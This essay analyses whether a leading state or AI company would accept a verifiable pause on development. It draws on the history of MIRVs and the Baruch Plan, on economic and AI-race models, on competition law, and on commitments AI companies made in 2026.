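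Spreading the work across many sites would also make cheating harder to spot. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest groups of chips, partly to protect trade secrets. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could link several smaller data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a worse case, where the work runs on thousands of consumer devices and checks on AI chips miss it entirely.

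A country can show what its declared chips are doing much more easily than it can prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this problem among the main challenges. Inspectors can look for hidden rooms, and suppliers of cooling or power equipment may know about undeclared buildings, but neither inspections nor supplier information can guarantee that no chips remain hidden.

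### What a leader should ask before refusing

A leader first needs to know how long its lead would last if it paused and its rival did not. The leader cannot tell this from the measured gap between the two countries' AI systems, because the gap does not show how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. The leader should also estimate how long the follower would take to catch up as of the end of the pause, when the follower would have more computing power.

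The leader then needs to know how soon it would learn of a breakout and how quickly it could respond. Suppose monitoring would take up to five months to expose a secret programme, and the leader would need another two to decide on a response and restart. In Gan's scenario, it would have five months to spare at the start of the pause and less than two after a year. After 18 months it would barely respond in time, and after two years it would be more than a month too late. This leader has good reason to refuse a two-year pause on those terms but could accept one of 18 months, or a longer one if the checks became faster over time.

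Slowing diffusion, for example by protecting research secrets better, could also lengthen the window. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion would raise the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Limiting new chips would directly address the cause of the shrinking window.

If the leader refuses to pause and races at full speed, its lead still shrinks, though by less than in a long pause. In the same scenario, racing cuts the follower's catch-up time to 9.9 months at its lowest. Stopping alone for a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as far as the 27% for a joint pause of the same length, but would leave the leader with no lead.

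## Offering terms the rival cannot accept

A leader that proposes terms its rival is sure to reject can avoid an agreement and let the rival take the blame. This is useful when the leader would lose the support of allies, legislators and voters by refusing openly.

Suppose a leader values continued competition at 70 and the proposed limit at 50, and an open refusal would lose it 5 in support. Refusing openly is then worth 65. Proposing the limit is worth 70 if the rival rejects it and 50 if the rival accepts, so proposing it is better only if the chance of rejection is above 75%. The leader therefore has a reason to keep adding conditions until the rival is almost certain to reject the proposal.

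### Telling a sincere demand from a pretext

A leader may demand an inspection that the rival has always refused. It may require the rival to give something up at once, while the leader does so later, when it is satisfied. It can also draft limits that cover the work the rival still has to do and leave out the work the leader has already finished.

Any of these demands can be sincere, and the text of a proposal rarely shows whether it is. Internal records are better evidence because they may show how officials expected the rival to respond. Two other useful signs are whether the government's own experts thought the condition necessary and whether the government was willing to drop it when someone suggested a less demanding way to verify compliance.

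Another clue is whether the government was ready to meet its own demand. In July 1969, John McCloy, who had advised several presidents on disarmament, told colleagues that the United States had pressed for elaborate inspections for years, and had pressed harder the more Moscow resisted, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. When American officials studied what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States, many of them were reluctant to accept inspections, especially at the Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviets were so stubborn, McCloy said, that the Americans never had to decide and "picked up some kudos without having to be put on the spot".

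At the same meeting, a Defense Department official suggested opening talks with a proposal that the United States might not accept in the end, to see how the Soviets responded. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked what would happen if they said yes. He added that it was difficult to tell a probing proposal from a serious one. Historians also find this difficult, especially when officials support the same demand for different reasons. A general may want inspectors because he fears cheating, while a president supports the demand because he expects it to end the talks.

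### The American lead in multiple warheads

In the late 1960s, the United States was developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that a single missile could send to separate targets. President Johnson had authorised the programme in January 1965 (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). The main justification was that extra warheads could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. They also added firepower cheaply, without increasing the number of land-based long-range missiles beyond 1,054.

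MIRVs gave each side a reason to fire first in a crisis. One missile with several accurate warheads could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, but one or two enemy warheads could destroy it before it was launched.

The United States first flight-tested a MIRV in August 1968. By June 1969, it had carried out seven tests and planned 21 more over the following year. The Soviet Union had tested a heavy missile, the SS-9, with three warheads, and American officials disagreed about how close this came to a MIRV. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Nixon that the Soviets might have moved ahead.

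### The advice on a flight-test ban

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, but flight tests were much easier to watch. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, cites the analyst Ted Greenwood, who wrote that the United States could detect every long-range missile launched from a Soviet test site. Radars and cameras on ships and aircraft near the point of impact could then distinguish the separate warheads. A MIRV test in which the warheads landed close together might be mistaken for a test of a simpler system, so a careful ban would cover every kind of multiple warhead.

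As with the hydrogen bomb, a test ban would be useful only until one side finished testing. Gerard Smith, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to act before then. In 1969 he proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing the number of missile launchers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that limiting only some weapons would shift the race to the others. His agency calculated that the Soviets might be able to aim 3,200 warheads at American silos by 1978, using 400 SS-9 missiles with eight warheads each. Two members of Kissinger's own staff came to support Smith's plan.

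At a meeting in June 1969, Nixon called the plan a gimmick that might be useful as propaganda, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. He wanted his negotiators to raise on-site inspection and told them, "if you give it away get something for it". General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed even a one-year halt to testing because it would leave American missiles with single warheads. He also thought the Soviets could evade a ban by testing MIRVs on shorter-range missiles.

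Wheeler's worry about evasion was a real objection to relying on outside monitoring. But when Kissinger asked in July whether a test ban needed inspectors, the Joint Chiefs' representative said only that the United States would want them for anything that raised doubts.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The month before, Nixon had told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Nixon did not let Smith, who led the American delegation, raise MIRVs or explore Soviet views on them. The Soviet delegation did not raise them either, and the American tests continued.

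By March 1970, the United States had tested MIRVs enough to stop at once and still deploy them with confidence, according to *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum (Spiers, 1970). The memorandum advised that the United States could adequately monitor a ban on flight tests from outside, but not a ban on deployment alone. The Soviets might still reject a test ban because it would stop them from catching up, which Spiers called a "negotiability problem rather than a verification problem". The Defense Department disagreed with him about the Soviet programme, which it thought was too advanced for a test ban to be practical.

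### Two proposals that did not meet

Nixon's advisers gave him four possible positions in April 1970, and he left the choice to Kissinger. The resulting American proposal banned the testing and deployment of MIRVs, provided that each side admitted inspectors, but allowed both sides to keep producing them. The United States had already tested its warheads, so it could have stockpiled them and installed them quickly if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union would have had no tested MIRV to stockpile.

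Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, lists further conditions in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The Soviets would have had to accept inspections of their anti-aircraft missiles, limits on improving those missiles, and the dismantling of early-warning radars. American officials had a reason for these demands. Spiers had warned that the Soviets might secretly upgrade anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads, and that the United States would then need MIRVs to get through.

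The Soviet counterproposal also favored the Soviets. It would have banned MIRV production and deployment but allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have developed their own MIRV during the ban. It also ruled out inspectors, although satellites cannot monitor a warhead factory's output. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of notes defending the administration's record, blames these terms for the failure to limit MIRVs. The notes are right about production, but they describe deployment as one of the easiest activities to verify, whereas Spiers had advised that it was one of the hardest.

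McCloy, by then chairman of a committee that advised Nixon on arms control, favoured combining the two sides' bans and dropping the inspections.

| Proposal | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 1970 | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet Union, April 1970 | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |
| McCloy's committee, December 1970 | Banned | Banned | Banned | None |

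The committee included Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, and Harold Brown, a member of the SALT delegation. It had told Nixon in June that inspectors would add very little to American confidence in a MIRV ban. In November, Soviet negotiators renewed their offer. In a letter of 1 December, which Kissinger (1970) answered on Christmas Eve, the committee urged Nixon to add a test ban to the Soviet terms. It pointed out that the United States had never offered a test ban without inspectors. New SS-9 tests suggested that the Soviets were starting a true MIRV programme, and the committee thought this might be the last chance to stop it.

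Kissinger answered that the Soviet offer did not look serious, since the Soviets had been "extremely coy" when the Americans probed it. He may have been right, but the American delegation never proposed what the committee suggested, which could have shown whether the offer was serious.

By then the United States could also have hidden a violation. It had deployed its first MIRVs in mid-1970, and Soviet satellites could not have confirmed that it had removed them. Because of the delay, a ban that each side could once have checked from outside now required Moscow to trust Washington.

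### The Soviet Union catches up

SALT I, signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers for five years but did not restrict MIRVs. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, both on land and at sea. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that MIRVs made up for this by giving the United States about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700. Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

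He was much less confident the following March, when he privately predicted "an unbelievable strategic problem" unless the United States could limit Soviet MIRVs. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. In April, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1973) gave Nixon three options. Two would have let the United States keep the MIRVs it had while leaving the Soviets with either none at all or none on land. The third would have let each side put MIRVs on an equal number of light missiles and banned them on heavy ones.

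In May 1973, Kissinger proposed that the Soviets stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, flatly refused. That August, Kissinger told a colleague that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". But he badly wanted a limit this time, so a leading actor can be sincere in offering terms its rival cannot accept. Sometimes it is asking too late for terms it could once have got.

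The Soviets began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them in 1974. According to Kieninger, they then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force. In November 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in Vladivostok that each side could have up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. The ceiling was so high that, by one American estimate, even a crash Soviet programme would not have reached it before about 1981. The two governments failed to turn the outline into a treaty in 1975 because they could not agree on a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles.

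### Kissinger's explanation

In December 1974, Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In 1979 he went further, telling the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs.

He explained the decision in a 1983 Time article, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. Congress was hostile to military spending during the Vietnam War, and MIRVs were the only new offensive programme with funding. The administration doubted that Soviet warheads would become accurate enough to threaten American missiles in the foreseeable future. He also wrote that the Soviets "ignored our hints" to discuss a ban.

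The point about funding is the best supported. Laird gave the same reason in 1985, and the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year during the talks. Kissinger's claim about accuracy is harder to accept, because Arms Control Wonk reports that he warned Nixon in July 1970 that Soviet MIRVs would eventually endanger American missiles in their silos. The claim about hints is weaker still, since Nixon had in 1969 barred his delegation from raising the subject, and the Soviets made their own proposal in 1970 and renewed it.

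Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, believed that Kissinger had demanded inspections because he knew Moscow would refuse them. Dobrynin wrote his memoirs long afterwards and had his own government to defend. But Kissinger partly supported this account in his own memoirs, where he wrote that the proposal would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

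### Was the refusal a mistake?

Kieninger thinks Nixon and Kissinger wanted to regain nuclear superiority, underestimated how quickly the Soviets would develop MIRVs, and damaged the better relations with Moscow that they were trying to build. He regards the first months of Nixon's presidency as a unique chance to stop the arms race.

Krepon agrees that the result was bad, but he argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that the main participants knew what would follow and accepted it because they wanted freedom to build. If he is right, Kissinger had thought about the danger and preferred the weapon, so his regret over not thinking hard enough is misleading.

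There is strong evidence that the American offer of 1970 was insincere. Nixon wanted to protect MIRVs, and he never offered a test ban without inspectors, though several groups of experts told him they were not needed. Whether a sincere offer would have succeeded is much less certain. Smith mentioned in July 1969 that lower-level Soviet officials had talked of agreeing quickly to a test ban, but he dismissed this as chatter. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security, but he doubted that Nixon could have forced a ban on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept it.

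In a 1977 paper, Potter challenged a different part of the story, the "myth" that a verifiable ban had become impossible once the United States finished testing and deployed its MIRVs. He did not deny that there had been an earlier opportunity. He argued that armed forces keep testing missiles after they deploy them, because parts age and commanders want proof that the weapons still work. The US Air Force planned to fire seven Minuteman III missiles a year for this purpose. If both sides stopped such tests for land-based missiles with MIRVs, their generals would gradually lose confidence in those missiles and might replace them with ones they could test.

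This would have worked slowly, if at all. Potter admitted that nobody knew how many tests a commander needs, and that a government mainly interested in threatening cities might keep its untested MIRVs, since hitting a city takes less accuracy than hitting a silo. He also expected strong resistance to scrapping working weapons. His proposal shows that a ban was still possible after the refusal of 1970, but had become much harder.

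Potter also questioned how much harm MIRVs did. By 1969, 29% of American long-range launchers were on submarines, which an enemy could not easily find. Even a very successful Soviet attack on the silos would have left the United States able to destroy most Soviet industry. The Soviet Union had more to fear at the time, because it kept about three-quarters of its strategic force in silos. The United States therefore lost an advantage and spent a great deal of money, but it could still retaliate.

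### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to give them up under international control. The original plan was prepared that March by a group led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the former head of a large public power authority. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The group's scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, did not believe inspectors could reliably police plants owned by national governments.

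President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch insisted on adding that any country that broke the rules would be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted in the United Nations and depended on its veto. Acheson thought the demand unnecessary and likely to make the plan fail. He and his colleagues had relied instead on early warning, because a government that seized an atomic plant would alert other countries long before it had a bomb.

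The order of events was another obstacle. Countries would first open their territory to surveys of raw materials and put their atomic work under the new authority. The United States would keep its weapons and its knowledge until the controls were working, and only then stop making bombs and dispose of its stock.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. These terms were just as one-sided, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. A United Nations commission approved the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not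 consent.

Historians still disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. Its demand for international ownership came from technical experts who thought weaker controls would fail, which is consistent with a serious proposal. Those experts had not backed the rule on the veto, but Baruch would not give it up. Truman told him that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. That could have been a pretext, but it was also a sensible fear. Barton Bernstein concluded that neither government would accept the risks the other required of it.

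In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so a milder American plan might also have failed. The Baruch Plan looks most like a sincere offer on terms that only the leading power could consider safe. The evidence that its drafters hoped for a refusal is much weaker than in the MIRV case.

### Whom these offers satisfy at home

Truman picked Baruch largely because senators trusted him, and the Senate would have had to approve any treaty. A negotiator who can win over sceptics at home may do so by proposing terms the rival will not accept.

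An offer the rival cannot accept can also prevent conflict within a government. In 1970, the State Department wanted to ban MIRVs, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them. Proposing a ban that depended on on-site inspection satisfied the State Department's wish for a ban and the Chiefs' demand for inspectors, while leaving the programme untouched. The Chiefs had already made that demand under Johnson. Kieninger found that Johnson and Rusk seemed willing to consider a MIRV ban in 1968, but kept quiet about it while preparing for talks because they expected fierce opposition from the armed forces.

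A programme with many supporters can also survive the loss of its original purpose. Potter lists the reasons officials gave for MIRVs at various times: to hit more targets, to penetrate Soviet defences, to strengthen one side in the domestic fight over missile defence, and to trade away later. The ABM Treaty let the Soviet Union keep its defences around Moscow but ruled out a nationwide system, which weakened the case for MIRVs as a way through Soviet defences but left the other reasons in place. According to Arms Control Wonk, competition among the weapons laboratories helps to explain why new warhead designs kept appearing, but not why each superpower ended up with more than 10,000 warheads.

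In 1970, however, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Edward Brooke, a Republican, that called for an immediate halt to deploying new strategic weapons. After that vote, refusing outright to discuss MIRVs would have hurt Nixon politically. Some officials also saw an advantage in Soviet defences. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, wrote that July that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviets kept their missile defences around Moscow.

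These pressures better explain how Nixon refused a MIRV ban than why he refused it. Krepon points out that Nixon was willing to anger hawks by opening relations with China and giving up nationwide missile defence. He could have fought them over MIRVs too, if he had wanted a ban.

Governments often defend a new weapon as a bargaining chip that they can build now and trade away later. This can make sense if the rival fears the weapon and cannot soon copy it. But the weapon becomes less useful in bargaining as the rival catches up, and the government becomes less willing to give it up as its armed forces come to rely on it. Krepon calls the bargaining-chip argument for MIRVs "risible" because neither superpower traded away such weapons during SALT. They began doing so only under Reagan and Gorbachev, some fifteen years after SALT I.

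Nixon tried to use the arms talks as leverage. In February 1969, he told Soviet ambassador Dobrynin that the talks would depend on progress in political disputes, and he wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. Moscow supplied North Vietnam with weapons but had limited influence over its decisions, so it could not have given Nixon all the help he wanted even if it had been willing.

By the spring of 1974, Kissinger could no longer use the American lead to bargain for limits on Soviet MIRVs. In exchange for them, he privately considered giving up either the B-1 bomber or the new Trident missile submarine, both expensive programmes that were still unfinished.

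## Companies ahead of their competitors

A company that leads in a dangerous technology faces different pressures than a country does. The first company to sell a new product can win customers who are hard for rivals to lure away. Investors can sell their shares and employees can move to a competitor if they think the company is falling behind. Unlike great powers, companies also have a government above them that could enforce an agreement. But competition law may forbid the agreement, because companies can harm their customers by holding back products together.

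Employees can also push a company towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when Anthropic hires someone who chose it for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Investors have less reason to welcome a slowdown. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

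### Why a leading company may outspend a newcomer

Suppose a company sells the only product of its kind and earns 100 from it. A patent on a competing product is for sale. If a newcomer buys the patent, the two companies will cut their prices and earn 30 each, so the newcomer would pay up to 30 for it. The established company would pay up to 70, because competition would reduce its earnings from 100 to 30. It can outbid the newcomer by paying slightly more than 30, and it may then leave the patent unused.

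The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described this logic in 1982. The established company outspends the newcomer whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors would earn together, as in the example, where a monopoly earns 100 and two competitors earn a combined 60.

An agreement not to develop the competing product would save the established company the 30 it spends on the patent. The newcomer would sign in return for a small payment, because it would have lost the bidding anyway. A leader in this position should therefore want a joint halt, as long as it starts before the newcomer enters the market. Customers would be worse off because they would keep paying monopoly prices.

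Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends the most is certain to get the patent. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the established company may spend less than the newcomer if success is uncertain and the new product would completely replace the old one. The established company has less to gain from a breakthrough because some of the new profits would replace profits it already has, while the newcomer would gain a new business. A leader in this position would be glad to slow down if the newcomer did too.

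### When the leader works harder

Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987) studied longer races, in which a company needs several breakthroughs and cannot be sure how soon each will come. They found that the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows.

Suppose the prize is 100, the leader needs one more breakthrough and the follower needs two. If the leader makes the next one, it gets the 100 and the follower gets nothing. If the follower makes it, the two are level, and each will spend so much on the last step that it can expect to net only 30. The leader therefore gains 70 by making the next breakthrough before its rival does, while the follower gains 30.

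Two evenly matched companies waste 40 units of the prize by racing, so they have the most to gain from slowing down together. A company that is far ahead gains less from an agreement because its rival has already become discouraged and slowed down. A company that is only slightly ahead would save a lot of money, but it would lose heavily under any agreement that let its rival catch up, so it will want terms that preserve its lead.

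### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added the risk of disaster. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each starts with some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

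A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − 0.3. Winning that way is worth about s − 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5s. The follower prefers to let the leader win if s is at most 0.6. The leader therefore chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

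The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 53% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More information also increases the danger in these examples, because teams that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. But more information lowers the risk for two teams if capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and enmity (e) is 0.5. The risk is then 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities.

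The model does not let teams make a deal, but that option is easy to add. If both teams in the earlier example had to choose full safety, the leader would still win, and there would be no disaster. The leader's result would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. A leader in this model should therefore ask for a strict safety standard that applies to everyone. Someone would have to check that both teams comply, because the follower could still win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7. If e is 1, the follower gets nothing either way and has no reason to sign.

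That conclusion assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, that each team chooses its level of safety only once, and that more safety always means less speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster harms all companies equally. A company that expected to escape the worst of it would take more risks.

In a laboratory version of an AI race, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought higher immediate payoffs, but the player who chose it accumulated risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) attributes unsafe choices partly to opponents' actions and fear of falling behind, not only to a taste for risk. The players risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how companies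 treat dangers to everyone else.

### When rivals know how close they are

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the same kind of race. Its model has two countries but could equally describe two companies. The paper calls a race decisive if a small performance advantage makes winning very likely. With a performance advantage of 0.5, a team has a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10.

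They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team gains more by cutting safety. Teams compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On average, races are safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had assumed the most decisive race possible, in which luck plays no part.

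This matters for a pact because inspectors may reveal how close the rivals are. If the pact later collapsed, two companies that had just learned they were evenly matched might race more recklessly than before. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that each side's basic capability is fixed, so their model doesn't cover a follower catching up during a pause.

Whether companies can slow down together without a contract depends on how dangerous they think the race is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can move at any speed from a full stop to the maximum, and can change speed at any time. When the danger is low and the firms are equally safe, no stable outcome keeps both at a slower pace permanently. Greater danger, faster progress on safety and more patience all favour slowing down.

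### Competition law

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause in developing AI could count as such an agreement.

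Even if a court considered the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the law's basic policy. A company that lost such a case could have to pay three times the damages.

Felstead compares several ways to arrange a pause.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Likely effect |
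|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | Small, because rivals continue |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order a pause | Medium | Could work like a joint pause |
| The companies sign a pact with each other | High | Could be effective if they can check compliance |
| A law requires all of them to stop at a set level of danger | Low | Could be effective, but Congress is unlikely to act soon |

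Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pact more reliable, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement exists. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

Legal doubts may already have limited cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that worries about competition law may have been the reason, though each company would also have wanted to protect its unreleased work.

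Critics suspect that companies want an exemption for their own benefit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* charges, much as Sacks does, that strict rules would protect established companies from new ones. The suspicion is reasonable because, as Gilbert and Newbery's example shows, a leader can profit from a joint halt even if the technology is harmless.

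Competition law helps explain why leading AI companies have no formal pact. It does not explain why a company that thinks its own work is too dangerous would continue, because that company can legally stop on its own. The law also does not prevent companies from asking for legislation, as several have done, although the US government opposes any slowdown.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, some of the company's promises depend on what its rivals do. Under the previous policy, it had promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did.

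Anthropic has promised to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, an AI that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build a similar model. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It has also promised to match its competitors' safety measures if every competitor at that level has strong ones, and to delay its own work if necessary.

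Neither promise applies when a company has only a narrow lead over a careless rival, the situation in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts the most dangerous race. As in their model, the leader takes only as much time for safety as its lead allows. The policy does not say how many months make a lead significant, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one.

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could have forced the company to stop. Both reasons are plausible, but the change also removed a commitment that could have made Anthropic lose its lead.

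In June, the company's research institute went further, saying it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Felstead points out that a market leader was offering to stop work on its most profitable products. However, the offer did not include a date, inspectors or conditions for restarting.

### The proposals of September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

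1. Each leading AI company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limit how fast AI improves, with government help where competition law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not require companies to sacrifice commercial advantage or the United States to give up its lead. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. The economic models predict that a leader will ask for limits on everyone, so Anthropic's request does not show how much the company would give up.

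Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but said research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse by customers, but a company could still use the withheld models to build better ones.

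Meta dissented, and Garekar reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, also dismissed the risks as overblown. A pact among only the willing companies would let the others catch up, so even a leading company that sincerely wants restraint has a reason to insist on legislation.

Later that month, Trump and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord is voluntary, so a company that signed it can still refuse to slow down. Audits would make a later agreement easier to verify, but would not by themselves limit how fast anyone works.

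The trade-off between transparency and security also affects evaluators. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have given evaluators some access, but not as much as employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. This suggests that a leading company may limit even inspections it proposed itself.

### What the companies have done alone

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said in November that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. It proposed requiring companies to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT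 Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

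Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). But Anthropic continued smaller research projects that would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when training starts. But Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and the blog accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The blog also reports an earlier, longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of its lead of several months.

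These examples suggest that a leading company will sometimes give up some of its advantage. They are weaker evidence that one would accept a binding limit, since each company chose when to stop and can restart whenever it likes. Better security also protects a company's own secrets, so Anthropic had a commercial reason for part of its delay.

### Have leading AI companies refused a deal?

No leading AI company is known to have refused a concrete, verifiable agreement to slow down, but no rival or government is known to have offered one. Such an offer would have to specify which companies must stop, what work they may continue, who checks them and when the limit ends. Until a leading company has to accept or reject terms like these, it can support a general rule without giving up much.

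Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor would always refuse. That may be right, but a conditional offer can still be sincere. A company can want everyone to stop together and still have good reason not to stop alone.

Amodei came closest to a refusal in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons included the danger that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, the technology's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons would disappear if China verifiably paused too. Thezvi therefore asked him whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he would not, Anthropic supports joint limits that slow the race but not ones that halt it.

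## Leaders who accepted limits

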